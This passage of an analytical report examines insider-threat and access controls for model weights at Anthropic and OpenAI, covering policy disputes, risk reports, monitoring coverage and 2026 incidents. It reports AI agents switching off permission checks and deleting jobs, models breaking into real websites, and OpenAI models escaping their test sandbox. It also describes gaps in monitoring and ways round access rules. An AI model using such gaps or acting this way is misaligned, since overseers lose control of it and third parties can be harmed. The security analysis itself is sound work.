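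The boundary is hard to apply because attackers often work through insiders. If a criminal gang takes over the researcher's laptop, the attacker is an outsider and in scope. The gang then has her access without her cooperation, so Anthropic has to defend against much of that access anyway. The case is less clear if the gang threatens her until she helps. Anthropic lists coercing employees among the attacks it considered, and criminal groups are in scope, but an employee with her access is not. The policy has no rule for an attack that involves both a criminal group and such an employee.

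### The dispute over cloud providers

So far the insiders have been Anthropic's own staff. Claude also runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of those companies compete with Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that these arrangements probably put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), makes the following argument:

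1. Anthropic committed to strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. That includes any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. All three companies hold Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres.
4. With a senior executive's support, a team at one of them would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
5. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.

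Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He did not call Anthropic's choice reckless, but he complained that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, which matters if outsiders are to treat the policy as a real constraint.

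The text lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers in scope and contains no exception for companies that host Claude. Anthropic must document how its models meet the same criteria in a partner's environment, and in the May 2025 report it requires partners to have equivalent controls, including insider threat protections and approval for access to model deployments. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote in reply to Habryka that ASL-3 protections extend to every environment where Anthropic deploys its models, including cloud providers, and that Anthropic had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partnerships.

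Another exclusion in the policy might apply, which leaves out roughly ten non-state groups with "state-level resourcing or backing" that can develop new kinds of attack using software flaws unknown to the defender. Habryka thought this did not cover the cloud companies, partly because a team standing next to the server would not need such an attack. But the exclusion depends on what an attacker is capable of, not on the method it uses. Google and Microsoft employ some of the world's best security researchers and have larger budgets than many governments. Habryka objected more convincingly that if these companies qualify, it is hard to see how the list could stop at about ten. This exclusion may be Anthropic's strongest defence in the text, but the company's staff relied on the footnote about insiders in their replies instead.

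**Physical access** is a factual question that the policy cannot settle. Habryka inferred where the weights are from the many regions in which the cloud companies sell access to Claude, which is reasonable but indirect evidence. He also cited an Anthropic paper on measures that would make it much harder to read a model from a machine's memory, and argued that most of them are not yet standard in data centres. On the other side, Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own operators have no way to reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. But that was only a review of the design. Nobody has published a trial in which a well-funded team, with its management's approval, could take apart the machines that run Claude.

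The main disagreement was over what "insider" means. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, answered that the May 14 change put the scenario out of scope. He counted people with authorized access at a partner company as insiders, and cited the US government's cybersecurity agency, whose definition seemed to support him. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. At this level of capability, the attackers he worried about were individuals and small groups of terrorists.

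Security specialists commonly use "insider" in Karnofsky's broad sense, and the EU Code of Practice also defines insider threats broadly. Anthropic's policy never defines the word on its own, but its footnote dividing insiders into basic and sophisticated is attached to the phrase "internal employees". An Amazon technician is not an internal employee of Anthropic, so the footnote's placement supports Habryka's reading. He also reported that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic shared Karnofsky's reading, though a critic's informal poll of his acquaintances is weak evidence.

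**The meaning of "access"** caused more trouble for Anthropic's side. Habryka estimated that the definition of a sophisticated insider covers some 2,000 to 3,000 people if it includes partners' staff. He and others had pictured 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to model weights. But the footnote refers to access to systems that process weights, which is broader. A technician who can log in to a server running Claude has access to such a system, even without permission to access the weights. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he had asked around and was still not sure why the footnote was worded that way.

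With this concession, whether the technician is in scope depends on who counts as an insider and what counts as access. If only Anthropic's own people are insiders, he is an outsider, and a corporate espionage team that uses him is in scope unless the exclusion for the most capable groups applies. If partners' staff are insiders and any access to the machines counts, he is a sophisticated insider and out of scope. If partners' staff are insiders but only authorized access to weights counts, he is a basic insider and in scope. Under the literal reading of "access", Anthropic promises less, so it can comply more easily. Karnofsky's reading is more protective and requires Anthropic to be able to stop the technician.

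Karnofsky accepted that consequence. He wrote that he considered partners' employees with physical access but no authorized access to be in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he did not know all the details and the judgement was not his to make. He added that putting an attacker out of scope does not mean Anthropic would be unconcerned about a theft by that person. By this point the two men disagreed mainly about whether a cloud company could extract the weights, rather than about what Anthropic had promised, and neither could offer public evidence to settle the question.

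The dispute was about cloud companies, but the same question about access applies to Anthropic's own employees. For example, an Anthropic engineer might maintain the servers that run Claude but have no permission to handle its weights. She is out of scope under the footnote's literal wording but in scope under Karnofsky's reading, which would mean Anthropic claims to be highly protected against her. So although Anthropic published the exact wording, outsiders don't know which employees the May 2025 change removed from the standard.

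The policy also gives Anthropic the last word on its own compliance. It commits the company to "evaluate" whether it is highly protected, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Under another footnote, the company will follow the judgement of either of them where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, and will try to clarify the wording in the next update. An argument like Habryka's can show that Anthropic's security falls short of a natural reading of its promise, but showing a breach of the policy's procedures would be much harder, because those procedures let Anthropic choose the reading.

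Habryka suggested adding an explicit exception for major cloud providers, using a different word for the people Anthropic means to exclude, or at least defining "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the text. Anthropic published no further revision of that version, and in February 2026 it replaced the whole policy with version 3, which is built around risk reports and a safety roadmap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a later edition of version 3, recommends that the industry adopt controls that apply even to the chief executive.

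## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, safety roadmap and access incidents

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions set standards that the company had to meet before it could train or release more dangerous models. Version 3 mainly requires Anthropic to publish a list of goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Outsiders have since learned much more about the company's insider controls, including how some of them failed, but Anthropic now makes fewer promises that anyone could show it had broken.

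### Goals in place of commitments

Anthropic argues that if it paused to build safeguards while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic still commits to its ASL-3 protections, so nothing already in place has weakened. But RAND's SL4 is now only an industry recommendation. Protection against insiders with the most access, including the clause about the chief executive, is also only recommended. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to favour it, mainly because they value the new disclosures. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own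 progress and decides what to redact.

When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. This rule is especially useful for tracking insider controls. If Anthropic dropped two-party control, for example, it should have to disclose this within about six months.

Version 3.4 of the policy, the last in its changelog, took effect on 8 July 2026 and reduced the number of employees who see a full Risk Report. Anthropic had promised the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. Anthropic explained that some of the information was sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization" as the company grew.

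Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version of a report. A report must undergo full outside review only if it covers a model past the policy's threshold for automating AI research and is redacted so heavily that the public cannot assess its conclusions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request an outside review.

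### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development by 1 January 2027. This is the roadmap goal most directly relevant to insiders. Anthropic would keep "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and use AI to analyse them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

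Such records could help with the powers that two-party control barely restricts. For example, an engineer with permission to train a model could use that permission to make the model favour her own interests. This would involve no unusual download, and the evidence might be spread across a code change, a new batch of training data and a training run, each of which looks ordinary by itself. A central record would let a reviewer put them together. Its value would depend on who can edit the records and who receives alerts about senior colleagues.

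Anthropic has reported little progress. The roadmap's update log has twelve entries, the latest dated 19 October 2026, and none concerns this goal. The policy lists "eyes on everything" among the company's plans for models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In a securities filing in November 2026, about seven weeks before the monitoring was due, Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

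The other security goals have moved further. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of finished and revised targets, shows how two of them changed.

| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Open, with no entry in the update log |
| A strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic had just added data-centre and platform security |
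| Prototype of research work under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", though with little work on physical controls |
| Prototype that ties a model's outputs to a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |

The last prototype could expose an insider who secretly swaps or alters a model, because it checks that outputs come from the approved weights. While building it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all the text its models produce and process internally. The signatures have revealed one harmless fault.

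The extreme-security prototype is relevant to the risk of theft. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, in a notable change, it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, the board and the Trust. Wide circulation makes sense because Anthropic wants many departments to work towards the same goals. But it redacts the public version partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections, and a malicious employee can read the full version.

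### What the Risk Reports disclose about controls

The first report, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), rated the risk of sabotage by the company's AI models "very low but not negligible". Anthropic based that rating partly on internal monitoring and security controls. The monitoring included automatic checks on proposed code changes and on staff use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Opus 4.6, the model staff used most, was already working inside the company with and without a human operator.

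The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, has a longer appendix on monitoring internal use. It separates "asynchronous" monitoring, which reviews activity afterwards, from "blocking interventions", which can stop an action before it happens. Blocking interventions include weight security, code review and isolated test environments.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, two Claude models monitor samples of internal traffic. One checks every extended-reasoning output from the most common agent tools, the software through which Claude carries out tasks. The other has access to both sides of an exchange and checks a quarter of the consequential actions taken through common coding tools. Coverage of most other traffic is well below 1 percent. Software then removes false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to researchers.

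Anthropic acknowledges that this monitoring misses some use of AI agents and that there are simple ways to turn it off. It describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted report, which is reasonable. The gaps matter more for human insiders than for Claude, the main subject of the monitoring. An employee may already know which tools Anthropic watches closely and can choose another, while a model would first have to find out.

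The August report describes an incident in an unmonitored session. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the permission bypass. Monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

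There is no sign that this employee meant harm. Someone who did could have used the same freedom less noticeably, and might not have deleted anything colleagues would miss.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, doubts more generally that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. Claude models had broken into real websites during outside tests, and the company discovered this only when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look back. The commentary also gives Anthropic credit for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

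The same report covers "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which Anthropic intends to use only internally. Staff can therefore have access to a more capable model than customers do for longer than a short period before each release, and only controls on internal use matter for such a model.

On weight security, the August report lists ten controls. They include two-party approval, egress limits and hardware security keys, which Anthropic had described in May 2025, as well as:

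- a requirement that staff use approved devices
- a list of the only programs allowed to run
- restrictions on where staff may store data in the cloud
- fresh authentication every hour for privileged cloud accounts
- rejection of privileged operations from unapproved network locations

The hourly requirement is one of the few figures Anthropic has published about how its access controls work. It limits how long a thief could use a stolen session, but an hour could be enough for someone who already knows where to look.

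Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether, say, two-party approval has a caveat. The protections still exclude sophisticated insiders and state attackers who can chain together previously unknown software flaws. When Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, it argued that the models did not warrant protection against such insiders. It now also acknowledges that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar of protecting against both groups.

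### Contractors with unfiltered models

In April 2026, a tip from outside the company led Anthropic to a few contractors who were using its models for purposes unrelated to their assigned work. The contractors, who worked for companies that label training data, had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the August report, this access remained available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

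Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, or breach the company's core networks.

A much larger failure occurred on the same kind of platform, without a stolen key. Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to converse with its models and judge the answers, and it uses the results in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons filters did not run on any of this traffic. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

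The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged, so no alert could reach a reviewer. Anthropic had left the vetting of these workers to the vendors, many of whom could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It concedes that before April 2026 someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make the model misbehave.

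Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had typed during those eleven months. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

| Source of the conversation | Number flagged | Read by staff, as The Next Web reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same systems | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

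Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations they read, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

That is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about a deliberate infiltrator, who by Anthropic's own account could have taken a red-teaming job. Such a person's questions would be among the 378, of which staff read a random sample of 30, or about 8 percent. That sample would probably reveal misuse if it were common, but could easily miss a single infiltrator. Misuse would also be hard to spot in the 757 conversations from Anthropic's own teams, since a safety researcher's job can include asking dangerous questions.

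In both incidents, people could use a model without having its weights. Two-party control and egress limits could have worked perfectly without preventing either incident, and neither would count as a failure of the ASL-3 Security Standard, which concerns theft of weights. But for someone who wants help making a weapon, an unfiltered model behind a web page may be nearly as useful as a stolen one, and they don't need the hardware to run it.

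Anthropic could end this access, unlike access to a copied model, but it cannot take back answers that someone has already received. This access also involves far more people than the 100 whom RAND would let run their own code on the weights.

The gap opened the same month that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, and those filters are a central part of them. It was still open when the February report rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic retroactively raised that rating to "low", explaining that it had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. It also wrote that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

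### Changes to staff access

Two weeks after the August report, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced further changes. These were mainly a response to the tests in which Claude had reached real computer systems, but several affect employees.

Anthropic says it now monitors most other forms of staff use of AI agents with frontier models after the fact. It was also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards, but these were not yet in place. Controls meant to prevent mistakes, such as the outdated instructions on the sensitive cluster, may not stop an employee who is trying to get around them.

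Anthropic made other changes as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026, to which it temporarily reassigned roughly 150 product engineers. The company reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic unless it is specifically permitted. Anthropic also expanded activity logs for individual machines, and software now reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

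The reduction in standing access shows that some accounts still had it almost a year after Anthropic described two-party control as implemented. This is consistent with the May 2025 report, which acknowledged exceptions, and standing access does not necessarily include permission to read the weights. But reducing the exceptions was part of an effort that took priority over other work, which suggests that they were more than a few leftover accounts. Anthropic has not published the number of accounts with standing access before or after the reduction.

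### METR and the limits of outside review

METR carried out the most direct outside test of these controls. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time of the August report. An attempted attack is better evidence than a review of documents, but this one tested the monitoring of AI use and does not show whether an engineer could copy the weights.

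METR's published reviews deal mainly with danger from the models themselves. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers working under these terms can find a bad argument, but they have to rely on the company's statement that a control works.

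METR's access improved that autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Three weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

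METR had deeper access, but the public did not see much more of the evidence. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted evidence. The same terms would suit a test of insider controls, since an evaluator could report, without publishing the method, whether an attempt to bypass two-party approval succeeded.

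Anthropic also used Claude to check its August report for omissions. It gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to staff messages, internal documents and the company's code, and published the resulting criticisms. One was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about model behaviour, when it could have published a less detailed account. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The check revealed an omission that the public could not have found, although a developer's own model is not an independent auditor. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the whole report, but had not done so when the report was published.

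Giving reviewers, human or AI, deep access also creates more insiders. A METR evaluator with employee-like access may see what most of Anthropic's customers and some of its own staff cannot, so Anthropic has to apply its access rules to the reviewers who check those rules.

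## OpenAI's published account of securing its research infrastructure

OpenAI published the steps its staff take to reach model weights almost a year before Anthropic published its own. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published on 5 June 2024, describes the company's training clusters layer by layer. OpenAI called it a snapshot and expected the controls to change, so parts of it may already be out of date. The post describes research systems that run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, while an undated job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes a team that protects weights "across multiple cloud environments".

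The post covers only research systems. OpenAI must also keep weights on the servers that run ChatGPT, and it does not explain in the post which staff can access those copies.

### Logins, clusters and secrets

The first layer is identity checks, for which OpenAI uses Microsoft's Entra ID service. The service checks logins, applies stricter verification when a session looks risky and flags unusual activity. This works mainly against outsiders with stolen accounts, since a researcher who intends to misuse her access can still log in from her usual place at her usual time. The post does not mention hardware keys, but IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI uses YubiKeys, a common brand, to protect employees and infrastructure from phishing.

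Once a researcher has logged in, her work runs on clusters managed by Kubernetes, software that distributes jobs across many machines. OpenAI assigns permissions by role, following the principle of least privilege, and automatic rules limit each job's privileges and network connections. Some riskier tasks run inside gVisor, which adds a barrier between a program and the machine running it.

The clusters also block all outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list. This restricts where data can go, unlike the volume limits that RAND recommends and Anthropic later adopted. Such a list stops an engineer from sending weights to her home server, but it does much less if an approved destination accepts uploads that she can read back from outside. OpenAI used private network routes to keep the list short, which helps, but it described no limit on volume or speed.

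Secrets are the passwords and keys that people and programs use to prove who they are. OpenAI keeps them in key management services, and only authorised users and programs can retrieve or change them. A training job needs a way to open the storage that holds its weights, so an engineer who can read the job's credentials may be able to open that storage without getting access approved for her own account. OpenAI does not say whether reading such a secret requires a second person's approval.

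### How AccessManager handles a request

Staff who need more access than they have go through AccessManager, a service that OpenAI built for the purpose. Suppose a researcher needs the weights of an unreleased model. As OpenAI describes the process, it would go roughly like this:

1. She searches AccessManager for the storage that holds the weights.
2. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the company built this feature, suggests roles that would open it.
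3. She requests one of them.
4. AccessManager sends the request to the approvers named in the policy for that role.
5. Because the storage contains weights, more than one party has to approve.
6. Her permission expires after a set period unless it is renewed.

OpenAI uses GPT-4 to help employees find the right role to request. A role is a bundle of permissions, and a large company has so many that few employees know which one they need. It is easiest for an employee to request a broad role that a colleague already has and that is sure to work, but that role may also give her access to many things she doesn't need. If software can find a role that covers only the storage account she needs, she has less reason to request the broad one.

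GPT-4 can also suggest the wrong role. OpenAI says people check the suggestion, first when the employee makes the request and again at a multi-party approval step "if the policy for the specified role requires it". That condition matters because the first check is weak. If GPT-4 suggests a role that is too broad, the employee still gets the access they need and may not notice the excess or have any reason to report it. An approver is the only other person who could object, and the policy for some roles may not require one.

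The rule about weights still applies despite the condition. OpenAI states without qualification that access to storage containing weights requires multi-party approval. But the rule covers a resource, while AccessManager attaches its requirements to roles, so OpenAI has to make sure that every role that can open that storage carries the strict policy. A broad administrative role created for another purpose would bypass the rule if it also gave access to the storage without that policy. So might a role that lets its holder run code on machines where the model is already loaded, because the weights are in memory there and the holder doesn't need to open the storage. OpenAI may well have closed both routes, but the post doesn't give enough detail to tell.

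OpenAI's account also doesn't say who writes the policies or who can edit them, so a reader can't tell who could remove the second approval. It doesn't define "multi-party", which leaves unclear whether the researcher counts as one of the parties and whether renewing a permission requires the same approvals as the original request.

OpenAI wrote that these controls reduce the risk of "unauthorized internal access" as well as of compromised accounts. A year later, Anthropic cited only the risk of compromised accounts to justify its own two-party control.

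### Build pipelines and exceptions

OpenAI manages its research infrastructure through code, which automated pipelines test and deploy. It restricts who can create, open or start these pipelines, partly because the pipelines have access to secrets. It also requires multi-party approval before anyone merges code into the branch that gets deployed.

The pipelines also enforce the approved configuration whenever the infrastructure changes, usually several times a day. If an engineer opened a network route by hand, the next run should close it. This is a useful control, but a route left open for a few hours can be enough to copy out a model. At a gigabyte per second, copying the hypothetical 2-terabyte model from earlier would take about 33 minutes.

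OpenAI allows exceptions to all of these measures. It says that research sometimes requires rapid changes, and that in some cases it is "vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls". Anthropic also disclosed exceptions, but listed them as something to reduce, while OpenAI presented them as part of the design. OpenAI does not say how many exceptions it has, who grants them or whether one can apply to the storage of weights.

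### Added protections for unreleased weights

OpenAI says its protections for unreleased weights "may include" four measures. Two are multi-party approval and a list of approved destinations. The third keeps the storage on private connections to reduce its exposure to the internet and requires users to authenticate through Azure. The fourth is a "mosaic" of detection tools whose details OpenAI intentionally withholds.

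It is sensible for OpenAI to withhold the details of how it detects misuse, but this leaves almost nothing in the public account about what happens after access is approved. A researcher with a valid permission has passed all the controls that OpenAI describes except the network limits. Whether anyone would notice her copying more than her project needs depends on the details OpenAI has withheld.

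OpenAI hired a "leading third-party security consultancy" to try to break into its research environment, and its own staff also run simulated attacks. It did not name the consultancy or publish the findings. It also did not disclose whether the testers started with an ordinary employee's credentials, as RAND's SL3 calls for, or from outside, which is a much less relevant test of insider threats. OpenAI was still "exploring compliance regimes" for the research environment at the time, so the security certificates it already held for its products may not have covered that environment, where it kept unreleased weights.

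### Proposals that read like practice

A month earlier OpenAI had published a companion post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), which proposes security controls rather than describing existing ones. The proposals include two-person rules, bans on carrying storage devices in or out of data centres, and switches that could wipe a site remotely. OpenAI wrote that putting its six measures in place at the scale advanced AI needs would take "research, investment, and commitment".

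The post is more useful for explaining why model weights are hard to protect. A developer can't keep them on a machine with no internet connection, as the owner of a valuable digital key, such as one that controls a cryptocurrency reserve, can. A model earns money only while customers can reach it, and researchers can improve it only while their code can reach it. OpenAI also notes that weights have to be decrypted before use, so encryption protects them only until then.

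OpenAI's main technical proposal would keep the weights encrypted until they reached the AI chip, and only chips with the right cryptographic identity could decrypt them. An engineer who copied the encrypted files onto a disk couldn't run them. OpenAI warned that this technology was new and that similar protections on ordinary processors had had security flaws. The proposal also wouldn't help against someone with permission to run her own code on an approved chip, unless other controls limited what that code could output.

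OpenAI wanted the same protection against its suppliers. It argued that the model weights must be out of reach of unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, and of anyone who steals their credentials or recruits them. Habryka and Karnofsky later argued about Anthropic's promises concerning this same threat. OpenAI avoided such a dispute in 2024 by stating a goal without claiming to have met it. The only measure it described as current was using its own models to search security records too large for human analysts to review.

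### From the Preparedness Framework to data centres abroad

OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The second rule is more relevant to insider access, because staff can work with a model for months before customers see it.

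Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

In May 2025 the company launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build data centres with foreign governments, which brought new people, such as local operators and officials, near its models. In its statement on security for the programme, OpenAI promised that "no individual or entity" would gain access without its "direct approval", backed by monitoring and audits. It also planned to review deployments in advance, because some advanced models may be too risky for some locations. The promise to keep control away from the host is clear, but the limits on OpenAI's own staff are less clear, since "direct approval" could mean a committee's decision or one manager's.

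### The Frontier Governance Framework's four items

Unlike the 2024 posts, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a legal function. It is both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary that OpenAI provides under the EU Code of Practice. The main security commitments are in four short items, whose headings follow the last four groups of measures in the Code's security appendix, in the same order and nearly the same words. OpenAI uses "weights" in the first heading but switches to "parameters", the Code's term, in the second.

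**Protection of unreleased model weights.** OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and transit, monitors them continuously, and restricts access through controls "e.g., multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, and detailed logging". Multi-party approval is the most informative item on the list because OpenAI volunteered it; neither the Code nor SB 53 calls for it. OpenAI made this approval a requirement in 2024, but the document that California can enforce lists it only as one of three examples, so letting one engineer access the weights alone would not clearly break the commitment. OpenAI also leaves out some of the Code's more concrete measures, including the register of copies and the alerts for copying to unmanaged devices.

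**Hardening interface access.** OpenAI limits interface access to authorised staff, reviews the controls regularly, and monitors and rate-limits use. The rate limit is new compared with 2024, though OpenAI gives no figure, and "regular review" is looser than the Code's six months. The weakest wording is about granting access, which "may be monitored and logged". This wording doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping a record if an administrator quietly gives an accomplice access.

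**Insider threats.** OpenAI screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly and looks for unusual internal activity. It does not define "screened", which could mean a check of someone's CV or the repeated vetting that RAND recommends for people who can access weights. The item also includes running models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with restricted outgoing traffic. This belongs under insider threats because the Code counts an AI model as a possible insider. OpenAI does not mention checking training data for tampering or "personnel integrity testing", which the Code lists here and under its next heading.

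OpenAI says it checks its security through simulated attacks, penetration tests, vulnerability scans, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. It says the certified program protects model weights, among other things, but does not say whether the audits now cover the research environment, which still had no compliance regime in 2024.

None of the four items directly addresses an employee who alters a model, although SB 53 applies to unauthorised modification as well as transfer. Access controls may cover this, as may OpenAI's general aim of preventing "compromise". Misuse of an internal model is less well covered, because the framework's risk process applies to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight. This scope is similar to the narrow example in SB 53.

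| | June 2024 post | May 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party approval for weights | Required for storage that contains them | Given as an example of an access control |
| Permissions expire | Yes, after an unstated period | Not stated |
| Limits on outgoing data | Approved destinations only | Restricted by default; interface access "rate limited" |
| Staff screening | Not stated | Employees and contractors |
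| Who approves | "Authorized personnel", as each policy defines | Not stated |
| How many people have access | Not stated | Not stated |
| Exceptions | Allowed, with compensating controls | Not stated |

OpenAI may still use the measures missing from the right-hand column. It calls the list "non-exhaustive", and EU regulators are entitled to the full version. But only the later text has legal force, and it commits OpenAI to less than the blog post did on who can copy a model.

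### Tighter permissions in August 2026

OpenAI disclosed more about its research systems after its own models broke out of them. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, the models got past the controls separating them from the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this partly through an internal service that OpenAI used to fetch software packages, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Lists of approved routes generally have this weakness, because a route approved for one purpose can be used for others. A person with similar access might have found the same route.

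On 18 August, OpenAI announced its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced "standing privileges", meaning permissions that people or programs hold all the time. It was also improving its collection and monitoring of security logs. OpenAI gave no figures for the reduction in privileges. The change doesn't contradict the 2024 post, which promised expiring permissions only for sensitive resources, but it shows that two years later the research environment still had enough standing privileges to be worth reducing.

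The same announcement describes much heavier monitoring of models. OpenAI had previously not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Under the new system, detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access and data theft, among other things. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. The system monitors models, but an employee who used one to help steal data might also trigger it.

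For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The first public test of this rule came on 20 September. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model was reaching the internet, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

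### Has OpenAI replaced the Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI has apparently not replaced its Preparedness Framework, though it has been preparing to. When it introduced the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the newer document accompanies the older one. In August it announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* took to mean another version.

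On 1 September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 update of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated that day, links to the update and rates the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. Astra is the first model to reach that level, so the framework's rule about safeguards during development applied in practice for the first time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the end of September, says work is under way on a framework to codify the company's newer training practices. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page shows no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

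### The review before staff can use a model

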